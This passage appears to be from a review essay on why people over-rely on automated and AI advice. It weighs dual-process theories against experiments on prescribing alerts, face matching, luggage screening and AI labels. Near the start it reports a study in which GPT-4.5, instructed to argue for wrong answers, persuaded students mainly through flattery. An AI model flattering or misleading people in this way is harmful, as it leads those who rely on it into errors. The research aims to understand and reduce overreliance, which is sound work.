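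A student who followed GPT-4.5's reasoning closely might have accepted a wrong answer by the central route, so the students may only superficially resemble Petty and Cacioppo's uninvolved ones, who went by the source and ignored the content. In the exam study, strong arguments were those that had prompted favourable thoughts in a pretest, and GPT-4.5 could probably produce such arguments for wrong answers too.

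Later experiments in the same paper suggest that the students were responding to more than the source. Conversations persuaded people much more than a hint that gave only the adviser's answer. But the strategy most closely associated with success was flattery, which is a peripheral cue. The model persuaded people more often than human advisers did (83% against 65%), but their messages differed, so the difference may lie in their arguments. The paper infers how deeply people thought from the answers they chose, and the first experiment did not vary how much was at stake.

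#### Labels on flawed arguments

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) studied comments on news articles rather than advice, and changed only the stated source. They asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 comments on a five-point scale. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each person saw either one kind of label on all the comments or no labels.

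Sound comments got similar ratings under every label, averaging 3.84. Flawed comments averaged 2.40 with no label, 2.53 with an AI label and 2.59 with the label "AI with human assistance". They averaged 3.35 with a human label and 3.37 with the label "human with AI assistance". The human label closed about two-thirds of the gap between flawed and sound comments.

People in the two groups with the more trusted labels also took about three minutes less than the others, or about six seconds less per comment. Nahar and colleagues take this to suggest more heuristic thinking. They may be right, but time is an indirect measure, since people also read faster when they find nothing to object to. The findings also fit poorly with the idea that machines have special authority, because the human label made people less critical, while the AI label left them about as critical as no label did.

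Labels have a similar effect on ratings of financial advice. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated the same AI advice about half a standard deviation higher, for both overall quality and how well it fitted the situation, when it had an expert label than when it had no label. When expert and AI advice were both labelled "AI", people found the expert advice more readable and less misleading. The cue and the content both affected ratings, as additivity would allow, but ratings alone don't show how carefully people read.

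#### What the studies measured

An AI label does not always change how people respond to a message. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written political messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. About nine in ten people believed the label they saw, but messages with an AI label moved views 1.04 points less than messages with a human label, which was not a significant difference. By contrast, The Debrief describes an experiment with 433 people in which an AI label made accurate science posts less credible and often made false ones more credible.

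Neither theory predicts whether "AI" will be a positive or a negative cue, so a researcher can attribute either effect to heuristic processing. The theories make a firm prediction only if researchers first measure how much participants trust AI.

An AI's explanation is just as hard to classify. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) points out that showing a model's reasoning may help users judge its accuracy, but that length can also make people more likely to accept a message heuristically. The same explanation can therefore serve as an argument for users who read it and as a cue for those who only notice its length.

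Some studies try to measure the two kinds of thinking directly. In *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust*, a study of AI-generated videos, people who reported more systematic processing trusted the content more (coefficient 0.478), while those who reported more heuristic processing trusted it slightly less (−0.112). If overtrust came only from laziness, the signs would probably be reversed. But these are associations, and people who trust a video may be more willing to engage with it. *Would an AI chatbot persuade you*, a survey of 530 chatbot users, classified chatbot features as central or peripheral cues without varying any of them, so it can't show which route a user took.

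### How the predictions differ from the miser's

A plain cognitive miser takes any answer that saves work. The heuristic-systematic model makes different predictions in several situations:

| Situation | Cognitive miser | Heuristic-systematic model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little at stake, and the user notices evidence against a trusted aid | accepts the answer | thinks again, because confidence has fallen |
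| Little at stake, and the user distrusts the aid | accepts the answer | ignores the answer or checks it |
| Much at stake, and the evidence is clearly against the aid | accepts less often, if stakes matter at all | rejects the answer |
| Much at stake, and the evidence is ambiguous | accepts less often, if stakes matter at all | may still accept, with more reasons |

The trade-off between effort and accuracy also predicts the two low-stakes results, because users who notice contrary evidence or distrust the aid raise their estimate of its error rate. Ambiguous evidence with high stakes is therefore the best test between the theories. If people in that situation think carefully and still accept wrong advice, saving effort can't be the reason. This prediction holds even if, as Arie Kruglanski argues, cues and arguments pass through a single process.

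The sufficiency principle has the same weakness as explanations based on the effort of checking. A researcher who sees someone stop early can always conclude that the person wanted little confidence. Researchers can avoid this by asking people beforehand how sure they want to be. Jones and colleagues recorded how sure students were before and after each conversation, but not how sure they wanted to be, which the principle also requires.

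An experiment could test the ambiguous case by giving people an aid with a known record and varying both the stakes and whether the other evidence is clear or ambiguous. Participants would also list their thoughts, as readers of the XT-100 description did. The bias hypothesis predicts that higher stakes will make people less likely to accept wrong advice when the evidence is clear. When the evidence is ambiguous, people with more at stake should list more thoughts, most of them favouring the aid.

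## Objections to two-system theories and what they leave standing

Güss and Powell (2026) still rank dual-process theory among the most influential theories in cognitive psychology, but critics have disputed for more than twenty years whether thinking divides into two kinds. Researchers who study automation bias often say that a user accepted a wrong answer because they stayed in System 1, but how much that explains depends on what System 1 is.

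### Features that come apart

Popular accounts describe System 1 as fast, automatic, effortless, unconscious and prone to error, and System 2 as the opposite. Keren and Schul (2009), in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, question whether such theories are coherent and supported by evidence. Their main argument is that these features don't always occur together. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, raise the same objection to a version with four pairs of features, in which one type of process is intentional, controllable, conscious and inefficient and the other is the reverse.

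One of their examples is the bat-and-ball puzzle, as quoted in the forum post *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*. The first answer, 10 cents, is uncontrollable, because no experiment has made people think of another number instead, such as 8 or 13 cents. But it is also intentional, because people think of 10 cents on reading the puzzle only if they intend to solve it. So a standard example of System 1 thinking has one feature attributed to System 1 and one attributed to System 2.

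Accepting a machine's answer can also combine features of both systems. A pilot who shuts down an engine on a false fire warning may act within seconds and with little thought, yet he does it on purpose and could stop himself. Researchers therefore can't conclude from his speed alone that he couldn't have done otherwise.

Evans and Stanovich agree that the features of each kind of thinking don't always occur together, but deny that this refutes two-system theories. They are responding to Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer, who pointed out in 2011 that six either-or features make 64 possible combinations, of which a two-system theory would allow only two. Evans and Stanovich reply that no theorist they know of predicts perfect alignment, and that the distinction needs only one feature that always separates the two kinds of thinking. In *The Insidious Number Two*, Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues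 (2018) similarly reply to Melnikoff and Bargh that contemporary theorists have explicitly rejected the view they criticize.

This seems a fair defence of the theorists, but it doesn't help anyone who uses the looser version to explain overreliance. Someone who infers from users' quick acceptance of an answer that they accepted it carelessly, without effort or awareness, is assuming that these features occur together, an assumption the defenders have given up.

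### The narrower distinction

Evans and Stanovich now write of Type 1 and Type 2 processes instead of System 1 and System 2, because the older terms wrongly suggest two places in the brain. A Type 1 process is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears, and it makes little demand on working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it. Type 2 thinking needs working memory and involves keeping a supposition separate from what one believes, as when someone supposes that the ball costs 10 cents and works out what the bat and ball would then cost together. Speed, awareness and accuracy tend to go with one type or the other, but not always.

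If Type 1 thinking is thinking that doesn't require working memory, a lot of careless acceptance is not Type 1, because following a chatbot's explanation takes working memory even if the reader skims it. Evans and Stanovich distinguish types of thinking from modes, which are styles of Type 2 thinking that range from slow and careful to quick and casual. They treat need for cognition, a measure of how much effort people put into Type 2 thinking, as a difference in mode. A user who reads a recommendation, finds that it sounds right and moves on may well be thinking in the casual mode. If so, the effort explanation covers this user, because a casual check takes less effort than a careful one, but it would be wrong to say that slow thinking never started.

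Stanovich also splits Type 2 thinking into the ability to override a first answer, which intelligence tests measure, and the disposition to try, which questionnaires measure. This roughly matches the difference between users who cannot check an automated system's output and those who prefer not to.

### One process or two

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argue that a single kind of process can explain both intuitive and deliberate judgments, because both follow rules. Evans and Stanovich answer that any process a computer can model follows rules in some sense, so the fact that both kinds of judgment follow rules can't show whether they come from the same mechanism.

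The test case is belief bias, people's tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked people whether the conclusions of short arguments followed from the premises. One argument ran: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow. Another had the same form and an absurd conclusion, that some millionaires are not rich people. These are the shares of people who accepted each kind of argument, over three experiments:

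| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conclusion follows | 89% | 56% |
| Conclusion does not follow | 71% | 10% |

In belief-bias tasks, both logic and belief affect people's answers. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer see this as only a conflict between two rules, and Evans and Stanovich concede that the answers alone can't show more than that. Their evidence comes instead from studies in which people have to hurry or hold something else in memory. Logical accuracy then falls and belief bias rises, whereas people should have guessed more if the task had simply become harder. Brain scans also show that different areas are active when people answer by logic than when they answer by belief. People of higher cognitive ability resist belief bias better, though in one study they did so only when told to reason logically.

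Single-process theorists can still argue that people under cognitive load switch to an easier rule. Evans and Stanovich find this implausible given all the evidence, but the load results don't rule it out. Two strategies of different difficulty might also use different brain areas even if they were the same kind of process.

Whether reasoning involves one process or two matters little for explaining overreliance. People tend to accept an aid's answer, like a believable conclusion, before they have examined the case for it, and both kinds of theory predict that more people will accept it under load. De Neys similarly says that his own argument applies equally to one-process and two-process theories. In principle, a single process with adjustable effort should make people check a little more for every extra dollar at stake, whereas a switch between two processes should make each person start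 checking once the stakes are high enough. But if people switch at different stakes, the group average will rise gradually in either case, and experiments on advice mostly report group averages.

### Right answers that come first

A more damaging objection is to the assumption that some answers are available only through deliberation, which De Neys calls exclusivity. On the usual account, the quick answer to a puzzle like the bat and the ball is wrong, and people who solve the puzzle have corrected that answer by thinking.

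Researchers test this with the two-response method, which Valerie Thompson and colleagues used in 2011. Each person answers every problem twice:

1. They give the first answer that comes to mind, against a deadline, often while also remembering something unrelated. This is meant to leave no time or attention for deliberation.
2. They immediately see the problem again and take as long as they like over a final answer.

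If right answers come from correcting wrong impulses, people whose final answer is right should mostly have started with the wrong one.

In *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys (2017) ran four experiments with this method, using tight deadlines, a memory load and other procedures to suppress deliberation. Participants often gave the right answer at the first stage, quickly and with high confidence, although a tempting wrong answer was available. De Neys reports the same pattern across several later studies, including some on the bat-and-ball puzzle. People who are right after reflection were typically right from the start. Melnikoff and Bargh's example therefore needs a small correction, since some people's first answer to the puzzle is 5 cents.

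Nobody can be sure that the deadline and the load prevent all deliberation. Dual-process theory does not specify how long an answer must take to count as deliberate, so a defender of exclusivity can always argue that the constraints were too weak. De Neys admits that this makes exclusivity impossible to refute outright, but he notes that stricter deadlines and heavier loads typically left the results unchanged. Defenders who dismiss the constraints as too weak would also have to give up some of their own evidence, which came from the same kind of constraint.

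Deliberation still helps a little. In one of the largest studies of reasoning bias, by Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), limiting people's ability to deliberate reduced their average accuracy across many classic problems from 62% to 52%. Some of the 52% may be lucky guesses, but if right answers depended on slow thinking, we would expect a much larger fall.

The source of the quick correct answers is less clear. De Neys thinks people have practised the relevant principles, such as comparing fractions, until they became automatic, but says there is little direct evidence for this yet. Other researchers suspect that quick answers track surface features that usually go with valid arguments, rather than validity itself.

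#### Losing a right answer to a machine

Some of Shaw and Nave's participants who followed the chatbot's wrong answers would probably have solved the puzzle alone. On the traditional account, the chatbot stopped these people from doing the slow thinking that would have led them to the right answer, 5 cents. On De Neys's account, in which right answers can also be intuitive, some of them may have already had 5 cents in mind and given it up.

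A follow-up study by Bago and De Neys suggests why someone might give up a correct first answer for a chatbot's wrong one. They asked people to justify their answers at both stages. People who were right at the end could usually explain why, but those who gave the same right answer at the first stage often struggled to. Someone with only a hunch is then comparing it with the chatbot's fluent argument for a different number. Deferring to that argument isn't lazy, and it may even feel like the more careful choice.

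The two-response method could test whether people accept an aid's wrong advice because they haven't started deliberating. Participants would see the advice together with the problem, answer against a deadline, and then answer again with no time limit. If that is the reason, many should drop the advice in their second answer. If they keep it after using the extra time, lack of deliberation can't be the whole reason. A comparison group should answer only once, without a deadline, because people may stick to a first answer merely to be consistent.

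### Sensing that something is wrong

People who get these problems wrong often seem to notice that something is off. De Neys uses two trays of marbles to illustrate how researchers show this. A person draws one marble and wins a prize if it is red. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red. The small tray gives the better chance (10% against 9%), but people often pick the large one because it has more red marbles. In a control version, the large tray holds eleven red marbles, so it has both more red marbles and the better chance of winning.

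People who wrongly pick the large tray on problems like the original usually take longer and feel less confident than they do on the control version. This happens even under time pressure and cognitive load, which suggests that the better answer affects them without deliberation. Some studies, including two that De Neys cites, have not found the effect.

If the same holds for advice, a person who accepts a wrong recommendation may have felt a doubt and overruled it. Experiments could test this by recording confidence and response time on each question and comparing questions on which the aid was right with those on which it was wrong. A user who never doubts needs something to draw attention to the conflict, but another warning would add little for a user who already doubts the advice and accepts it anyway.

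Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, agrees with De Neys's criticism of exclusivity but thinks De Neys still makes the mistake that underlies exclusivity. Experiments that set one mental process against another show whether the first interferes with the second, but reveal little about how the second works on its own. Tests that give people wrong advice have the same structure. The share of people who follow the aid shows how often its answer prevailed over their own reasoning, but reveals little about how good that reasoning was.

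#### What starts slow thinking

De Neys's other objection concerns the switch from fast to slow thinking. If System 2 starts when an impulse conflicts with the deliberate answer, it must already have produced that answer, and so must already be running. He thinks the usual repairs fail. Some theorists suppose that a light form of deliberation detects the conflict, but then the heavy form wouldn't be needed to find the answer. Others add a third system (unrelated to Shaw and Nave's System 3) to compare the first two, but it couldn't do so until System 2 had produced an answer. Running both systems all the time would waste effort on easy problems.

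One could also argue that people switch to slower thinking only when somebody tells them to or when no impulse comes to mind. De Neys considers this coherent, but it doesn't explain how some people catch the mistake without help. The claim that an aid's answer "feels right, so slower thinking never starts" has the same gap. It describes the pilots who shut down the wrong engine but doesn't explain what made the others check.

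His own proposal is that fast thinking can produce several answers of different strengths, and that deliberation starts when the strongest are too close to call. With two answers of strength I₁ and I₂, each between 0 and 1, uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

and a person deliberates for as long as U is above some threshold. De Neys built this for reasoning problems, but an aid's answer fits into it easily. Suppose that "10 cents" has strength 0.8 for someone, "5 cents" has 0.6, and the threshold is 0.7. Then U is 0.8 and the person stops to think. If a chatbot says "10 cents" and this raises the strength of that answer to 0.95, U falls to 0.65 and the person doesn't. If the chatbot says "5 cents" and raises that answer by the same amount, to 0.75, U rises to 0.95 and the person has more reason to think than before.

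On this model, wrong advice is most dangerous when it agrees with a person's impulse, while right advice that contradicts the impulse prompts thought.

De Neys calls the model preliminary. As written, two answers of strength 0.1 produce as much uncertainty as two of strength 0.9, which he says is probably an oversimplification. Anyone can also fit the model to any result by choosing the strengths afterwards. To avoid this, an experimenter would estimate the strengths from the first answers and confidence of people working without the aid, then predict which problems people with the aid would stop thinking about.

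Frankish (2023), in *Toward dual-process theory 3.0*, proposes that System 1 generates and sustains System 2 thinking as well as starting it. If he is right, an aid that changes a person's intuitions may also steer the deliberation that follows.

### When the error is the only evidence

Evans and Stanovich say that perhaps the most persistent fallacy about their theories is the belief that Type 1 processes cause all bad thinking and Type 2 processes lead to right answers. In work on overreliance, this belief leads to a circular explanation. A user accepts a wrong answer, the researcher concludes from this alone that the user was in System 1, and then cites System 1 to explain why the user accepted it.

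Gawronski, Sherman and Trope (2014), in *Two of What?*, distinguish research on which inputs produce which outputs from research on the processes in between. Measuring how often people follow wrong advice is research of the first kind, so it doesn't show whether users never looked at the evidence or looked and sided with the aid.

Quick acceptance can also be sound. Evans and Stanovich call an environment benign if it offers useful cues that people have learned through practice to respond to, and fast responses usually do well there. An aid with a long record of being right provides such a cue. An environment is hostile when familiar cues mislead, or when someone arranges them to exploit people who rely on them, as advertisers do. The model that Jones and colleagues instructed to argue persuasively for wrong answers created a hostile environment.

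People can use slow thinking to justify a wrong answer as well as to correct it. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, D, 3 and 7. People have to pick the cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The right choice is A and 7, since a 7 with an A behind it would break the rule, but only about 10% of people choose it. Many choose A alone, or A and 3, apparently because the rule mentions them. When asked why, they justify their choice by the logic of the task. Evans and Stanovich know of no case in which someone said they chose a card because the rule mentioned it.

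Users who explain why they accepted a machine's wrong answer will therefore probably also give good-sounding reasons, whatever actually led them to accept it. Giving reasons also does not show that they thought before accepting the answer.

Response time is not much better as evidence of which type of processing someone used. Evans and Stanovich list inferring Type 1 processing from speed among the common fallacies. An experienced radiologist may check a recommendation properly in a few seconds, while a novice may spend a minute finding reasons to agree with it. Response times are more informative when considered alongside confidence. Thompson and colleagues found that people who feel sure of a first answer spend less time rethinking it and change it less often, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy. A short response time may therefore mean only that the answer felt right,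 and a fluent explanation can also produce that feeling.

Researchers can avoid this circular reasoning by measuring the process separately from the outcome. They can record whether users opened the evidence, test whether a memory load changes how often users accept advice, or compare the thoughts of people who accepted correct advice with those of people who accepted wrong advice. Each of these methods can produce results that contradict the explanation, which a count of errors cannot.

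### Effort without two systems

On the usual two-system account of error, the right answer takes deliberation, and people avoid deliberation because it is effortful. Evidence from the two-response method counts against the first claim, known as exclusivity, but not against the second.

The aversion to mental effort has evidence of its own. In the card-deck experiments by Kool and colleagues, people avoided the more demanding deck whether or not they noticed the difference, and this result doesn't depend on how many kinds of thinking there are. The formula for when checking is worthwhile assumes only that people have some aversion to the effort of checking. A single-process theory must also assume this aversion to explain why people don't think as hard as they can about everything. De Neys observes that even if all thinking were deliberate, people would still have to decide when to stop.

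His own model leaves this out, since U depends only on the strength of the competing answers. He suggests adding the opportunity cost of thinking, which is the value of whatever else the person could do with the same attention. He also points to research on mental effort that models people as deciding whether to concentrate by weighing the costs against the benefits and the chances of success. With opportunity cost in the model, a busy user would stop deliberating about an aid's answer while still unsure of it if another task became more pressing.

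Effort-saving can explain less when the right answer is intuitive. A person who accepts an aid's wrong exit from a 50-by-50 maze has avoided the work of solving it. But when the right answer comes to mind unaided in a couple of seconds, there is little work to avoid. If a person gives up that answer for the machine's, effort-saving can explain the choice only if it spares them some other work, perhaps working out why the machine's argument is wrong.

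## What mental load and time pressure do to acceptance

If people accept an aid's wrong answers because checking is too much work, they should accept more of them when they are busy or in a hurry. Experimenters test this by raising cognitive load, the demand that a person's current tasks place on working memory and attention. They add a second task, interrupt the first, give people harder cases or set a deadline.

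Mental load and time pressure change more than the effort of checking. Someone with a second task has less attention for the check, but may also decide that the second task matters more. Someone returning from an interruption may have forgotten what they were checking. A harder case takes longer to check, but it also makes people more likely to be wrong without the aid, so following the aid becomes a better policy. A deadline leaves less time both to read the aid's answer and to test it. In the formula for when checking is worthwhile, a busy person may have a higher c, a lower d or a higher f, and we can't tell which from a count of accepted errors.

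Load is also hard to measure. Researchers ask people how hard they worked, time their responses, or see how much worse they do on a second task. But people give high ratings both when a task forces them to work hard and when they choose to, and they may respond slowly because they are overloaded or because they are being careful. Performance on a second task shows how much capacity the first one leaves, if people don't neglect the first to keep up with the second.

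Load can also make people follow more of an aid's advice, whether it is right or wrong. This greater dependence may be sensible if the aid is good and the person is struggling. Tests of load, like tests of payment, therefore need to count acceptance of right and wrong advice separately and compare the results with those of unaided people under the same load.

### Several tasks at once

The belief that load matters goes back to experiments on monitoring. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh reported one in which 40 people flew a simple computer flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine instruments, and they had to catch any faults it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and rose and fell for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system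 caught far fewer of its failures than people with the variable one. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied.

The three researchers called this complacency, which means watching an automated system less closely than one should. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

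Load was not enough by itself, though. People whose automation had constant reliability missed many more failures than people whose automation varied in reliability, even though both groups were equally busy. The formula predicts both results, since looking at the instruments takes more away from a busy person's other tasks, and a person who sees the automation fail more often in some periods expects each look to be more useful. But these were omission errors, in which the automation missed a fault and people missed it too, so the experiment doesn't show whether busy people are also more likely to follow a wrong recommendation.

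In a later monitoring experiment, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) varied how hard the instruments were to read. Some people watched gauges with the danger zones marked, while others watched raw numbers and had to remember the critical values for four kinds of reading. People did worse with the numbers. Raw numbers make checking harder without adding a task, although people would presumably misread them more often even without automation.

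### Whether the answer is hard to verify

The monitoring experiments led many researchers to believe that automation bias occurs only when people are doing several things at once. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the studies and found the bias in single tasks too, typically when people were diagnosing a problem rather than watching for one and the aid's answer was complicated to verify.

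This explains the 1993 result without treating multitasking as special. Comparing one automated gauge with its normal range is easy, so people with no other task catch the failures. A doctor checking a suggested diagnosis has to combine symptoms, test results and medical knowledge, which is hard even on its own. Doing several tasks at once seems to add their complexity together, so a simple check can become difficult.

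Lyell and Coiera's review doesn't settle how mental load affects acceptance, because the literature is fragmented and few studies tested their results against a control condition. Researchers also disagree about what makes a task hard. Some define complexity by the demands on the user, and others define difficulty by the share of people who get the answer right. If difficulty is defined by the share who get it right, people will almost inevitably accept more wrong advice on difficult cases, because more of them would have been wrong anyway.

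Lyell and Coiera still concluded that the bias is associated with the cognitive load people experience in making a decision, and suggested that designers might reduce the bias by reducing that load. The idea that verification matters leads to the more specific prediction that extra work should do the most harm when it makes the aid's answer harder to check, and little harm otherwise.

### The prescribing experiment

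Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, ran an experiment that can test this. They asked 120 students in the last two years of medical degrees in Australia to prescribe for nine imaginary patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient came with a short history and a list of medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient. Students had to prescribe everything on the list except medicines they thought were errors. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine dangerous medicines potentially lethal, five serious and three significant.

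The system warned students about dangerous prescriptions. Each student had three patients with correct warnings, three with no warning system, and three with a faulty system. The faulty system gave no warning about the dangerous medicine and a false warning about a safe one, so a student could make one omission error and one commission error per patient. The team told students that the warnings were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check in a drug reference, which they could open from the warning. Students had no time limit.

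To vary the load, the team used three kinds of case:

- Simple cases had three medicines and three other facts, such as allergies or test results.
- Complex cases had eight medicines and nine other facts.
- Interrupted cases were simple, but while the student was reading drug information, a task appeared that required finding and remembering three facts and calculating a dose.

The table shows how many students made each error.

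| Error | Warnings | Simple | Interrupted | Complex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | none | 45.8% | 54.8% | 48.3% |
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | correct | 7.5% | 8.2% | 9.2% |
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | faulty | 79.2% | 79.3% | 75.0% |
| Left out the safe medicine | none | 3.3% | 6.0% | 12.5% |
| Left out the safe medicine | faulty | 69.2% | 59.5% | 64.2% |

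Students left out the safe medicine about 60 percentage points more often when the system gave a false warning than when they had no system. They also missed the dangerous medicine about 30 points more often when the system wrongly stayed silent than when it was switched off, although nearly half of them would have missed it anyway.

But the extra load did not make students more dependent on warnings in general or less able to tell good warnings from bad. They accepted slightly more false warnings in the simple cases than in the others, but the differences were not significant. Their acceptance of correct warnings barely changed, at 92.5%, 91.8% and 90.8%.

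The experiment was designed to detect differences of 25 points, so it could have missed a small effect. A rough calculation from the reported p-values suggests that complex cases are unlikely to have raised either kind of error by more than about seven points, which is small compared with the effect of the faulty system.

#### What the load left alone

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera reported in a separate 2018 analysis that the students found the complex cases more demanding. Without warnings, however, students missed about as many dangerous medicines in complex cases as in simple ones, and Lyell and colleagues suspect that the two levels of complexity were too similar. They also point to an experiment by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, in which family doctors chose treatments for imaginary patients. The doctors were less accurate on harder cases without the aid, but harder cases didn't lead them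 to make more commission errors.

The commission errors fit the idea that verification is what matters. A student who doubts a warning has to look up one medicine, whether the patient takes three or eight, so complex cases made the job longer without making this check much harder. The interruption did not make the check harder either, because the half-finished prescription was still on the screen when the student came back. The interruption appeared only when a student was reading drug information. The team excluded 62 cases in which it never appeared, and those probably include students who were checking least.

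The omission errors are harder to explain. A student who gets no warning has to look up every medicine to be safe, which is much more work with eight than with three. Yet with the faulty system, students missed slightly fewer dangerous medicines in complex cases than in simple ones (75.0% against 79.2%).

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, used the system's log to see what students had looked up. When students opened the drug reference, they spent about 34% of their time reading it in simple cases and 20% in complex ones. Simple cases typically took 2 minutes 45 seconds and complex ones 5 minutes 25 seconds, so students read for very roughly 55 seconds in a simple case and 63 seconds in a complex one. In complex cases, they spread almost the same amount of reading over nearly three times as many medicines.

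This looks like people limiting their effort, but it didn't lead to more errors. The researchers call this puzzling and suggest that both kinds of case may already have been complex enough to produce the full bias. Another possibility is that students looked up only the medicines that seemed suspicious, so a dangerous medicine would get about as much attention in a long list as in a short one. According to the log, students were about equally likely to open the entry for the dangerous medicine in both kinds of case, which supports this explanation.

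#### The load of those who made errors

According to the 2018 analysis, students who missed the dangerous medicine experienced less cognitive load than students who caught it. If overload caused omission errors, the students who missed it should have experienced more. There was no difference in load for commission errors.

Low load among the students who missed errors fits the effort explanation if load measures how hard people chose to work. Skitka looked for signs of saved effort in her flight experiment and found none, but the prescribing experiment provides one. However, catching the error could also have raised the load, because a student who notices a dangerous prescription then has to think about what to do about it.

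The log tells a similar story about how much students checked:

| Warnings | Share of time spent reading the drug reference |
| --- | --- |
| none | 34.0% |
| faulty | 26.6% |
| correct | 18.2% |

Students with a faulty system were also less likely to open the entry for the dangerous medicine than students with no system. Students who didn't open the entry that contradicted a false warning were more likely to obey the warning. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera think it very likely that less checking caused the errors. But they did not assign students to check more or less, and students who know more about medicines may both check better and need to check less.

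About 46% of the students who opened the entry contradicting the false warning obeyed the warning anyway. The researchers, like others before them, explain this as "looking but not seeing", in which people open the right information but don't pay enough attention to take it in. This would explain why students who avoided errors spent more time reading. Some students may also have read the entry properly and still followed the warning because they thought it was safer to leave a medicine out. The two cases look the same in the log.

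The participants were students with little prescribing experience, and their mistakes could not hurt anyone. About half of the warnings they saw were false, far more than "occasionally", so checking was more useful than they had reason to think. The experiment also left out the load of competing patients on a busy ward, which might well make it harder to take in the information in the drug reference.

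### Deadlines

Time limits usually make people follow an aid more. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier research by Rice and Keller (2009), in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone would have. People under time pressure tended to follow it and did as well as the aid or better.

In a simulated search for targets from a drone, time pressure made people depend more on an aid, whether its advice was right or wrong. This improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when it wasn't.

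In Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues' study of missile strike planning, planners under time pressure used the automation significantly more often, but the way they solved the problem did not change significantly. Using the automation more often does not necessarily mean accepting more of its mistakes.

#### Faces that disappear

Facial recognition is a clearer case because the aid's accuracy is known and the task is hard for people. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. After answering, people saw a simulated recognition system's decision and could change their answer. The researchers told them truthfully that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

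The system improved people's accuracy at every exposure time, most of all at the shortest. When it was wrong, accuracy fell at every exposure time, including ten seconds. On average, people using the system still did worse than the system alone, so they were both rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones.

The larger improvement under time pressure doesn't necessarily mean that people became more willing to defer. Suppose they switch to the system's answer in 60% of the cases where they disagree with it. If 80% of their own answers are right, switching corrects 12 of every 100 answers on the pairs that the system gets right. If a shorter exposure lowers their own accuracy to 65%, switching corrects 21, even though they are no more willing to defer. On the pairs that the system gets wrong, the same people would lose 48 right answers in every 100 at the longer exposure and 39 at the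 shorter one. If hurried people instead lost more right answers on these pairs, that would be good evidence that they had become more deferential.

However, each person saw only two wrong decisions in each block of 26 pairs, and the researchers had chosen pairs on which the real algorithm's score was close to its threshold. Such pairs may also be unusually hard for people, which would make wrong advice harder to reject.

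Deferring more under a deadline can also be right. If someone who is right 75% of the time disagrees with a system that is right 92.3% of the time, the system is right in about 80% of those disagreements, assuming their mistakes are unrelated. If a short exposure cuts the person's accuracy to 65%, the system is right in about 87% of them. The faces had also disappeared by the time the system's decision appeared, so people could only weigh their memory against the advice. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effort of checking.

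Hua and colleagues first ran the experiment with an easier face test. The results went in the predicted direction but were not significant, apparently because people were already so accurate without the system that it could make little difference. Time pressure seems to affect reliance mostly when it makes people noticeably worse at the task.

#### Searching luggage

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) recorded how much people looked at before deciding, which most deadline experiments do not. They showed 45 people X-ray images of bags and asked whether each bag contained a gun or a knife. After a glimpse of the whole image, participants uncovered it piece by piece with the mouse. They had five or ten seconds per bag, and for half of the bags an aid told them whether there was a threat.

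People with five seconds detected threats less well, and they uncovered less of the image when a bag contained no threat. A deadline has these effects on any search, with or without an aid, so they are not by themselves evidence of reliance. The aid was right 85% of the time, but people did worse with it than without it.

In each block of 60 bags, the aid raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon, so a "no threat" message was right in 22 of 23 cases and a threat warning in 29 of 37. Someone in a hurry could reasonably skip the search after a "no threat" message. The blocks had too few missed weapons to measure how often skipping it would let a weapon through.

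Two design choices may also hide some reliance on the aid. Participants knew that failing to answer in time counted as "no threat", so someone who ran out of time while searching and someone who trusted a "no threat" message could give the same answer. The researchers excluded three people from the five-second group who, in the second half of the experiment, either gave no responses or uncovered none of the image before deciding. If the aid was on in that half, anyone who decided without looking may have relied on it completely.

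The timing of the aid's advice seems to matter too. In two similar luggage experiments, people had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each image. When the advice came before they looked, the shorter limit hurt performance with or without the aid. When it came afterwards, the shorter limit hurt only people working without an aid. People may have used the late advice to make up for what they had no time to see. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

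#### Deadlines with AI advice

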